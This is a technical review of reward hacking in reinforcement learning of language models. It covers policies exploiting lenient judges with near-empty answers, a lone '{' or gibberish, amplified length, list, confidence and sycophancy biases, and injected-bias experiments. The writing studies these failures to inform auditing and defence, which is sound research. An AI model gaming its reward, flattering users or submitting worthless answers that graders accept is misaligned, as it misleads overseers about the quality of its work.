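The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.01. Raising the phrase's frequency from one response in 10,000 to 94% would take about 8.4 nats, for a penalty of 0.08. Starting from one in a million, the penalty would still be only 0.13. An accepted answer earned 1, so a judge this lenient could easily make the phrase worthwhile, and the only serious obstacle was sampling it.

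Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the starting policy wrote "Thought process:" and nothing else. But the phrase is a natural first line for an ordinary solution, so the policy only had to stop after writing it. The propensity of the bare phrase is the probability of opening with it times the probability of then stopping immediately. If the policy opened 5% of its responses that way and stopped immediately in one of every 500 of those, the bare phrase would appear once in 10,000 responses, or about 12 times among the run's 120,000.

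Twelve examples might not have been enough. The patterns that took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had earned at least 234 rewards first, although with a different policy and training method. But the policy could also have stopped after any other opening line. The judge accepted several of them, and the trained policy still used at least a dozen, such as "To solve this problem, follow these steps:". Rewards for stopping after many different openings could have taught the policy to stop early in general, before "Thought Process:" took over. This is a guess, but samples saved from early in the run could test it.

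The same reasoning suggests defending the judge by training it to reject answers that stop early. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, though. The model accepted the near-empty answers 12.6% of the time before this training, and training on the ordinary examples alone lowered that to 1.1%.

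### Two flawed verifiers, one exploited

Huang and colleagues trained one policy, again Qwen2.5-7B, against two related judges. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and only the answers it rejected went to the judge. The judges were the DeepSeek base model and R1-Distill-Verifier, which Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Lyu and colleagues later compared the same two judges.

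Fine-tuning improved the judge on ordinary answers. Among answers the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. To detect exploitation, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 steps, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. The same happened at about step 400 on another mathematics set and step 200 on a set of science questions. The policy was submitting a lone "{" or long strings of random characters.

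With the original judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades, even though that judge also failed the static audit. It accepted almost-empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% and 10.6% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge's flaws.

That can't be the whole explanation, because both runs began from the same policy and so were equally likely to produce "{" at the start. Part of the problem is that the audit averages over several characters in its category of empty symbols. For "{" alone, Lyu and colleagues found a much wider gap, 63% against 13%.

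Those rates matter relative to how often the judge accepts the policy's other responses. In another run by Huang and colleagues, on the same problems but with a different judge, the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.56. If acceptance was similar here, "{" did better than average under the fine-tuned judge and much worse than average under the original. Training with the original judge would then have discouraged "{" on most problems, except those the policy nearly always got wrong. So the comparison is evidence that the judge's acceptance rate matters as well as the policy's tendency to produce "{", and it doesn't require a stronger policy.

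Fine-tuning may not account for all of the difference either. Huang and colleagues' prompt for fine-tuned judges included the question, while their prompt for untrained judges omitted it and told them to reject nonsensical answers. If Huang and colleagues kept those prompts during training, Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that the original judge's prompt gave it some protection.

General-Verifier is a clearer case of a flaw going unused. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted gibberish 18.1% of the time, more often than the judge that the policy exploited with gibberish. But when they trained a policy against it for 700 steps on one mathematics set, they reported no hacking, and the policy ended up more accurate than one trained with rules alone. They also trained against xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without reasoning first and accepted no type of worthless answer more than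 1.1% of the time. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

### How often the strings could have appeared

Huang and colleagues don't report the starting rate of "{" or of gibberish, but their runs were very large. Each step used 1,024 prompts with eight responses each, so the policy had written about 3.7 million responses by step 450, or 48 times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. There was no KL penalty. The expected number of examples, if a string's rate never rises, is:

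| Training run | Responses | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, full run | 76,800 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Zhao and colleagues, full run | 120,000 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Huang and colleagues, to step 450 | 3.7 million | 369 | 37 | 3.7 |

The strings may also have been easier to produce than they appear. Huang and colleagues' judge read only the final answer extracted from each response, so a normal solution with a badly formatted answer could have sent it just "{". A response that breaks down into random characters can earn a reward and make further breakdowns more likely, even if no particular string recurs.

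An auditor who finds that a judge accepts a rare phrase can therefore dismiss the finding only for a particular policy and run length. A phrase that a policy is very unlikely to produce in 76,800 samples may be likely to appear in 3.7 million. But a policy that doesn't control where its answer appears can't learn to choose the position, however many samples it draws.

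## Small biases that dominate: length, formatting, confidence and agreement

If a policy answers the same question eight times, the answers usually differ in length, so the judge can reward longer ones in almost every group. Lists, confident wording and agreement with the user also vary between ordinary samples. Judges often have only a modest preference for these features, but training can act on it from the first step because the policy already produces them.

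### How a small preference becomes a large shift

Suppose the lengths of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the judge adds k points for each extra token. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy's average length rises by

kσ²/β

If that rise is measured in standard deviations, the KL divergence is half its square. With σ = 50 tokens, β = 0.1 and a bonus of 0.1 points per 100 tokens, the average length rises by 25 tokens, or half a standard deviation, and the KL divergence is 0.125 nats. This judge gives a response one standard deviation longer than average only 0.05 extra points. Feature A in the earlier example had a bonus 20 times as large at the same β, but it reached only 2% of responses.

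The increase in length is proportional to the square of the spread, σ. If σ were 100 tokens, the same judge would lengthen the average response by 100 tokens instead of 25. Two policies trained against one judge can therefore drift by very different amounts, and measuring only k in an audit would not reveal the difference.

GRPO can magnify a small preference further. Suppose eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of a slight bonus for length. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the longest response gets the same advantage as it would if the bonus were a hundred times larger. When quality also varies, the bonus makes up less of each advantage, but it persists over many groups, while quality differences unrelated to length average out.

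When a response either has a feature or lacks it, the policy learns about that feature only from groups that contain both kinds of response. If 30% of responses use a list, 94% of groups of eight contain both kinds, but if one response in 1,000 contains some odd phrase, only 0.8% of groups do.

### Length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) review the history of length bias in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that the responses people preferred were disproportionately long, and that policies trained on such preferences learned to write longer answers. The preference is slight. When a language model used a rule favoring longer responses to pick winners on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it matched 57% of people's choices.

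Judges' preferences can be similarly mild. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then showed both versions to reward models and prompted judges. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

Recent reward models may even favor shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. They compared each wrong answer with a correct answer of about 171 words, then with a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. An older model, built on DeBERTa, favored the padded answers. Several newer ones penalized padding enough to choose short wrong answers over long correct ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length and apparently overcorrected.

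Training, however, depends on how the judge ranks the lengths the policy actually samples, which rarely differ as much as 171 words and 477. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length within each set. On general requests, the correlations for the same five reward models ranged from −0.06 to 0.17. On grade-school mathematics, the correlations for all four newer models were between −0.02 and 0.03, so the penalty that Fein and colleagues found for heavy padding hardly affected ordinary samples.

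Even a correlation of 0.13 between reward and length can matter. If both are roughly normal, best-of-64 with such a judge selects responses about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average. Lamparth and colleagues used the reward model with that correlation, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, as the judge in their training runs. Without a length penalty, the policy's average response grew from 192 tokens to 204, and a limit of 256 tokens per response left little room for more growth. They don't report how much length varied in the starting policy, so readers can't check the formula above against this result.

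A judge can encourage longer responses without directly rewarding length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each response against a list of criteria. Most of the criteria asked whether the response included something. Lamparth and colleagues note that these criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and that responses that met more of them tended to be longer.

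Even with a strong judge, the trained policy improved mainly in completeness. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model overall and rated the trained policy lower for factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. These results come from single runs and correlations, but adding claims is an easy way for a policy to raise its score. A policy that can write four claims can usually write a fifth, and each extra claim is another chance to satisfy a criterion.

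A policy shortens its output just as readily when a developer rewards brevity. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that couldn't see the policy's reasoning and a separate reward for keeping that reasoning short. Rewarding the shortest reasoning in each comparison drove its length to zero. Some response is always the shortest, so this design offered a reward at every step without requiring anything new from the policy. A second design, which rewarded a target range, shortened the reasoning by 60% but lowered the policy's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The final design penalized only excess length, which gave the policy no target to move toward.

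### Lists and other formatting

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much more consistent preference for lists, with reward models choosing the list version of an answer 89.5% of the time. The bonus for lists could still be small, because even a tiny one decides a comparison between versions that differ only in format. People also tended to like the lists, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority less often about lists (around 15% of pairs) than about any other feature tested. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

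The preference probably comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding even less than 1% of biased data gives a reward model a significant format bias. Both best-of-n and an online version of DPO, which trains a policy directly on preferences, then exploited format biases. The paper's explanation is that changing a response's format is usually easier than improving its quality, which is an early form of the reachability argument.

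*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how quickly formatting can change, although the reward came from checking answers and not from a judge. It tracks a model's internal features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network has learned to pick out. The features whose strength rose most closely with the reward during GRPO responded to paragraph breaks, new lines, headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Training on grade-school problems raised accuracy on a harder set by 13 percentage points when scoring required the right answer format, but by only 3 points under lenient scoring, so most of the improvement was in presentation.

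One run described in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) fits the account poorly. A policy learning to write database queries used a certain format in none of its first 400 training responses and in 391 of its last 400. The judge didn't seem to cause the change, because the average reward fell from −1.10 to −1.41. It did, however, fail to penalize the format, which the final evaluation rejected.

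The format appeared in none of 400 responses, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%, so it may not have been especially rare at the start. But the ease of producing the format and a judge's preference for it don't together explain why it spread while rewards fell. The spread occurred in one run and not in runs with other random seeds.

### Agreement with the user

Most evidence on sycophancy comes from experiments that add a mistaken opinion to a question with a known answer. Fein and colleagues used questions that each reward model ranked correctly when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Prompted judges may be worse. The ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering, agreeable versions of answers roughly 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time.

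Shapira and colleagues measured the preference prompt by prompt. They used factual quiz questions in which the user pressures the model, either by saying "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" or by challenging its first answer and asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The researchers then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

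The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

To test whether this gap predicts behavior, they applied best-of-n selection to responses that a different model wrote without either instruction. As n grew, agreement rose on prompts where the gap favored it and fell on the others. They also compared a model before and after training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and found the trained version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts.

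This last result is puzzling because the reward models favored correction on most prompts. The policy's initial propensity to agree could explain it. Under a strong KL penalty, the change in agreement on each prompt is proportional to p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the share of responses that agree. Suppose the judge favors agreement on 35% of prompts, where the policy already agrees half the time. On the other 65%, the judge favors correction by the same margin, but the policy agrees only 5% of the time. The increase in agreement is then proportional to 0.35 × 0.25, or 0.088, and the decrease to 0.65 × 0.0475, or 0.031. Agreement rises overall because the policy's responses are more evenly split on the prompts where the judge favors agreement.

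Other explanations are possible, since the PPO comparison involves a single pair of published models whose training could have differed from this picture in many ways. The gap may also partly reflect style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions could produce responses that differ in warmth, hedging or length, which they didn't control. Because they fixed the mix at 64 and 64, they measured the judge's preference but not how often the policy would agree on its own. Their measurement can predict the direction of the change on a prompt but not its size.

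They also trace the gap to the people who label the training data. If the Bradley-Terry model describes those people's choices correctly, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. The reward model may therefore favor correction on average even if agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing response has a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward model favors correction on average.

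### Confident wording

Reward models also penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others direct. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

A judge's preference for confident answers should be easy for a policy to exploit, since leaving out a hedge requires no new skill. Yet in Lamparth and colleagues' runs without a length penalty, the average probability that the policy gave for its own answers being right was 0.81 before training and 0.80 after. Stated probabilities on quiz questions may not reflect the tone of ordinary replies, which the judge scored. Still, the judge's known preference produced no measurable drift in these runs, though drift did appear when they penalized length.

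### Penalizing the easiest feature

The obvious remedy for a bias is to subtract the feature from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. With β as the penalty weight and m₁ and m₀ as the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses, it is

β · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. If the judge gives every agreeing response the same bonus and otherwise scores the two groups alike, the penalty equals the bonus. They haven't tested this in training. The penalty also changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting responses. Within each group, the optimal policy still favors whatever else the judge overrates.

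Lamparth and colleagues tested a similar remedy for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat prompts and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps each, with a KL penalty weight of 0.02. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions answered in free text, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

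| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

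The length penalty shortened responses, as intended. But at a penalty of 8, the policy became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, while its MMLU score held steady. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which suppressing one bias redirects training toward another.

Hedging is a plausible link between length penalties and confident wording. Policies tend to write more when uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate. A length penalty increases the reward for confident wording, because deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but" now saves tokens as well as raising the score from a reward model that penalizes hedging.

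However, accuracy fell more than confidence rose. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at a penalty of 8. Lower accuracy contributed 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence 0.04. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model favored confidence among the trained policy's own responses, or whether the policy refused more questions. The penalty may have made the policy's factual answers worse for some reason other than a preference for confidence.

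The result fits the reachability account in that the policy shifted toward things it already did, such as writing shorter answers and stating more certainty. It had little chance to find anything rarer. The reported settings imply four responses per step, or about 2,400 in a run, so a phrase that the policy used in one of every 1,000 responses would have appeared about twice. A separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe found that the same reward model favored made-up quotations from officials and triple spaces between words. Nobody measured whether the trained policies adopted either, but triple spaces, at least, probably didn't appear often in so few samples.

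These runs are better evidence about sampling than about KL divergence. At a length penalty of 8 and a KL weight of 0.02, removing one token from a response multiplies its relative weight in the optimal policy by e⁴, or about 55, if the reward model's score stays the same. A policy near that optimum should have changed drastically unless the reward model scored longer answers high enough to nearly offset the length penalty. The trained policy's average response was only 22 tokens shorter than before training. The number of updates probably limited the change more than the KL penalty did.

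Lamparth and colleagues also didn't measure propensity as a predictor. They don't report how often the starting policy hedged, or how closely hedging correlated with length in its samples, so the runs can't establish that the policy became more confident because confidence was the easiest alternative. The rate at which the policy gave in to objections didn't change significantly, even though a length penalty might have encouraged agreement. In 14,375 replies from eight other models to people seeking judgment on a personal conflict, those that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter.

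Other policies may respond differently to a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three other models and found overcautious refusals.

### What a fixed audit can't detect

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses is guaranteed to reveal whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it, even to an auditor who knows each response's true quality.

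The proof uses three features, which can be read as length, confidence and quality. The original judge adds all three together, so it overrates length and confidence. The correction subtracts length. In the audit set, the three features are independent and vary equally, and the audit correctly shows that the corrected judge no longer depends on length.

Now take four starting policies in which each feature also has a variance of 1, but length is correlated with the other two in different ways. For normal distributions, removing length from the reward changes the optimal policy's average confidence by −c/β and its average quality by −d/β, where c is the correlation of length with confidence in the starting policy and d is its correlation with quality. The results are:

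| Length and confidence (c) | Length and quality (d) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | none | +0.5/β | bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | quality improves, but confidence also moves |
| 0.5 | slightly positive | −0.5/β | slightly negative | substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | none | −0.5/β | overcorrection |

All four rows use the same judge, correction and audit set, so every score computed from them is identical. Only the starting policy differs. This supports the reachability account, though the relevant property here is how features vary together rather than how often one appears.

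In this proof, "substitution" means any change in another irrelevant feature when quality fails to improve. This includes a fall in confidence, as in the third row. Confidence rose in the GRPO runs, and the same formula gives a rise when c is negative, meaning that the starting policy's shorter responses are also its more confident ones.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but fixed audits can still be informative. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance and 0.61 with PPO performance.

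A length correction can also fail simply because it reduces the bias across prompts but not among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a curve of reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it. On general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the responses, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n and GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt, so the pooled result does not show that the correction reduces length bias in either method. With one reward model, best-of-64 accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

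Measuring the trained policies resolves the ambiguity. The auditor trains one policy with the correction and one without, or substitutes best-of-n, which takes less compute, then compares average quality and average levels of the other suspect features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these averages are enough to distinguish the four outcomes, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all of this evidence. Twelve reported better results from the trained policy but didn't track the other features.

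The method needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and it can't detect a shift toward a feature that nobody tracked. An average can also stay the same while individual responses change.

An auditor who knows β can estimate what the optimal policy would do without training it, provided the audit set consists of the starting policy's own responses. The auditor weights each response by exp(r/β), once with the correction and once without. This should work well for features such as length and confidence, which vary in any reasonable sample. It fails when the optimal policy relies on responses that the starting policy almost never writes, because the sample then contains few or none of them.

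## Injected biases: rarity, correlation with quality, and difficulty of production

A natural judge has many biases of different sizes, so when training amplifies one, it is hard to tell why. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one bias of known size to a judge. Their training environment, CHERRL, gives every favored feature the same bonus, so an audit would rank all the features equally. Yet the policy exploited some features within 100 steps, others only after 450, and two not at all.

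### A bonus of fixed size

One judge grades each response against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for the chosen feature. The reward is

reward = quality score + 0.5 · (1 if the response has the feature, 0 if not)

The quality score excludes the bonus, so the researchers could track quality and bias separately during training. Two of them checked the score by grading responses from 24 training steps by hand. Their grades differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

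The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either medical questions or instruction-following tasks. In each run, the judge favored one of four features:

- **Words:** "empower" and related words in the instruction-following tasks, or a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" in the medical answers.
- **Tone:** a polite or reassuring closing.
- **Self-praise:** a remark that the answer meets the user's needs.
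- **Format:** a three-part structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

Wang and colleagues date the *onset* of exploitation to when the average bonus per response reaches a threshold of 0.08 to 0.12 and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature reaches a threshold of 15% to 30%. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and took the most common result. If the bonus is 0.5, the first condition means that 16% to 24% of all responses earn it. Onset is therefore when a feature has become fairly common, which may be long after the policy first produced it.

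| Tasks | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Medical | Format | not given | none | none |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
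| Instructions | Tone | not given | none | none |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to occur in good answers. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor ones.

Wang and colleagues use *discoverability* to mean how quickly a policy finds a bias, and *exploitability* to mean how quickly the feature then spreads. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in judges and other verifiers, cites these runs as evidence that exploitation depends on discoverability. But if onset is the only measure of discoverability, then discoverability can't explain the timing of onset. An explanation needs something researchers can measure before onset, such as propensity or the odds ratio.

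### The two settings without exploitation

Tone was the first feature the policy adopted on medical questions, but the policy never adopted it on instruction-following tasks. The reverse was true of format. The bonus was always 0.5, so its size can't explain either difference, and the result must depend on how the policy handles each kind of task.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the unused features were too rare. A policy rarely ends an instruction-following task with a reassuring remark or forces a complex medical answer into a rigid structure. They expect that the policy would have learned to do both with much longer training. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often the starting policy produced either feature. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, sampled their starting policies before training.

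Correlation with quality could also explain the two failures. A reassuring closing might break an instruction about how the answer should end, and a fixed structure might leave out medical details that the rubric rewards. To help separate these explanations, one could count how often each feature appears in a few thousand responses from the starting policy and compare the quality of responses with and without it. For instance, if the policy already used a reassuring closing in 5% of its instruction-following answers, rarity would be a poor explanation.

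### Whether the feature occurs in good answers

To calculate the odds ratio, Wang and colleagues counted a response as successful if its quality score exceeded 0.5. They then divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful responses and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.32/0.68), or 0.53. They used responses from the first 60 steps, before any onset.

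Within each set of tasks, the lower the odds ratio, the later the onset. If the order were random, the chance of this in both sets would be 1 in 36. But the evidence comes from six runs of one policy. Self-praise had the lowest ratio and latest onset in both sets, so something else about self-praise could have delayed its onset.

The proposed mechanism is reasonable, because when a feature occurs in worse answers, their lower quality offsets some of its bonus. The odds ratio is the same in either direction, so it also compares the odds of success with and without the feature. If half of the responses without the feature succeed, about 35% of those with it succeed at a ratio of 0.53, and about 52% at 1.09. If success were worth 1 point and failure 0, self-praise would raise the average reward by about 0.35 and the favored words by about 0.52.

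That difference seems too small to explain the timing on its own. As a rough model, suppose each training step multiplies the odds of attempting the feature by the same factor, which depends on how much an attempt changes the reward. Then

steps to onset ≈ ln(odds at onset / odds at start) / (k · (s · b + d))

Here b is the bonus, s is the share of attempts that earn it, d is the average difference in quality between attempts and other responses, and k is a constant for the speed of training. Reachability affects three terms in this formula. The starting odds depend on how often the policy already samples the feature, d can help or hinder the feature's spread, and s depends on how reliably the policy can produce the feature.

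With s = 1 and equal starting odds, self-praise should take about 1.5 times as long as the favored words, but on the instruction-following tasks it took 4.1 times as long. A modest difference in propensity could explain the extra delay. If onset means appearing in 20% of responses and the words started in 5%, self-praise would need to have started in about 0.35%. Real training may slow rare features further, since many groups contain no examples of them.

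The bonus of 0.5 is half of the quality scale, so a feature can raise the reward even if it usually occurs in poor answers. With a bonus of 0.1, self-praise in the same example would lower the average reward by about 0.05, and training would discourage it. For the milder biases of natural judges, correlation with quality may therefore determine whether a policy exploits a bias, as well as when.

Self-praise took longer to spread, but it lowered benchmark scores the most. A policy trained on medical questions scored 47.4 on the medical benchmark without a bonus, 44.4 with a bonus for words, 43.2 with one for tone and 36.1 with one for self-praise. On a test of instruction following, the scores were 33.3 without a bonus, 27.3 with a bonus for words or format and 23.7 with one for self-praise.

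The policy was already producing self-praise before onset. Two of the researchers examined high-scoring responses from 10 to 30 steps before onset, without knowing which stage of training they came from, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least weak self-praise in 90% of the medical responses and all of the instruction-following ones.

These figures overstate how common the favored feature was. A response counted as high-scoring if its total reward was at least 0.99, which took a quality score of only 0.49 with the bonus but 0.99 without it. The reported percentages are also consistent with a sample of only ten responses per stage. Still, by then the problem was no longer a lack of rewarded examples.

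### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The last column gives the step at which the favored words reached 60% prevalence or the format reached 30%.

| Feature | Bonus | Odds ratio, first 30 steps | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset step | Step at 20% | Step at 60% or 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, medical | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 133 | 139 | 168 |
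| Words, medical | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 91 | 93 | 111 |
| Words, medical | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Format, instructions | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 316 | 171 | 311 |
| Format, instructions | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 301 | 171 | 311 |
| Format, instructions | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 262 | 169 | 312 |

These results weaken the case for the odds ratio as a general predictor. At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the words had a lower ratio than the format over the first 60 steps, yet their onset came about 190 steps earlier. Over the first 30 steps, the words had the lower ratio at every bonus. The ratio may still help rank features within one set of tasks, but it doesn't rank these two correctly across sets.

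The ratio also depends on the length of the window. With a bonus of 0.5, the format had a ratio of 1.01 over 30 steps, which suggests no conflict with quality, but 0.86 over 60 steps. A ratio from a longer window may partly reflect changes already made by training. For tone on medical questions, the window ended only eight steps before onset.

A larger bonus clearly made the favored words spread faster, reaching 20% prevalence at step 80 instead of step 139. The format's prevalence followed almost the same path at every bonus, so its earlier onset may come from how onset is defined. The average bonus per response is the bonus times the share of responses that earn it, so an average of 0.08 requires 27% of responses at a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% at a bonus of 1.0. If the onset thresholds were the same for every bonus, a larger bonus would produce an earlier onset even if the policy behaved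 identically.

### A feature that spreads because good answers contain it

Correlation with quality can spread a feature even when the judge prefers answers without it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with the word "AI", inserted into answers whether or not it was relevant. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained "can you": helpful, safe answers full of the word, and unhelpful or harmful answers without it. On an ordinary mix of prompts, 19.4% of the policy's responses contained "AI".

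They then trained a reward model in the usual way. The policy wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst were paired as the preferred and rejected responses. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, while only the rejected one did in 0.1%. When people chose the best and worst responses for 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

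Given two responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model learned from pairs in which the word almost always appeared in the better answer, and it scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. PPO and DPO then both raised the share of responses containing the word from 19.4% to about 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%.

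The KL penalty in the PPO runs was too weak to matter. Moving from 19.4% to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.64 nats. At the penalty weight of 0.001, that minimum reduces the reward by less than 0.002, whereas the reward model scored the version with "AI" about 0.6 points higher in matched pairs.

Hahm and colleagues also tested four reward models that had not been trained on these pairs. All four scored the version without "AI" higher in most matched pairs. But when these models were used to select among the policy's own responses, the word still became more common as the number of samples grew. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored the version with "AI" about 4.5 points lower in matched pairs, but the policy's responses with "AI" averaged about 31 points higher than those without it because they were much better in other ways.

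A static audit would have correctly found these judges biased against the word. But Shapira and colleagues' covariance result implies that the effect of selection depends on how the word and the reward vary together across the policy's own responses.

The effect shrank when the correlation between "AI" and quality was weaker. When responses with the word were only slightly better than those without it, best-of-16 raised the share of responses containing it from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the share didn't rise, although the policy could still produce the word easily.

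The share of selected answers containing "AI" also rose without the trigger phrase. In a version where the good answers contained "AI" on all kinds of prompts, the share rose from 45.4% with one sample to 65.0% with two and 97.2% with 16. A judge that always ranked answers with "AI" first would have reached about 70% with two samples, so at that size selecting for quality raised the share almost as much as selecting for the word directly.

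Hahm and colleagues then used the biased preference pairs to train reward models for two ordinary policies in which the word had no link to quality. At the checkpoint with the best answers, PPO had raised the word's share from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The preference pairs alone could therefore cause some amplification, but much less than in the policy whose good answers contained the word. The comparison is imperfect because the base models differed.

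Such a feature is hard to remove when the judge has learned it together with quality. Under PPO, two reward-modeling methods designed to resist irrelevant features kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of responses, but the resulting policies beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time, counting ties as half. With a third method, the word reached 100% of responses, and the policy won more than 90% of the time.

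The researchers deliberately created the link between "AI" and quality, and the poor answers were often harmful, which made the quality gap unusually wide. They leave open whether such strong correlations arise in ordinary training. But the experiment shows that a policy's existing tendencies can determine which irrelevant features become more common, even under judges that would penalize those features in isolation.

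### Whether the policy can produce the feature reliably

A policy may produce a feature often enough to earn rewards and still fail in many attempts. Suppose an unusual structure earns a bonus of 0.5, but the policy completes it correctly only one time in ten, and attempting it lowers quality by 0.1 on average. An attempt then earns an average bonus of 0.05 and loses 0.1 in quality, so training will tend to discourage attempts, even though the successful ones score well above average.

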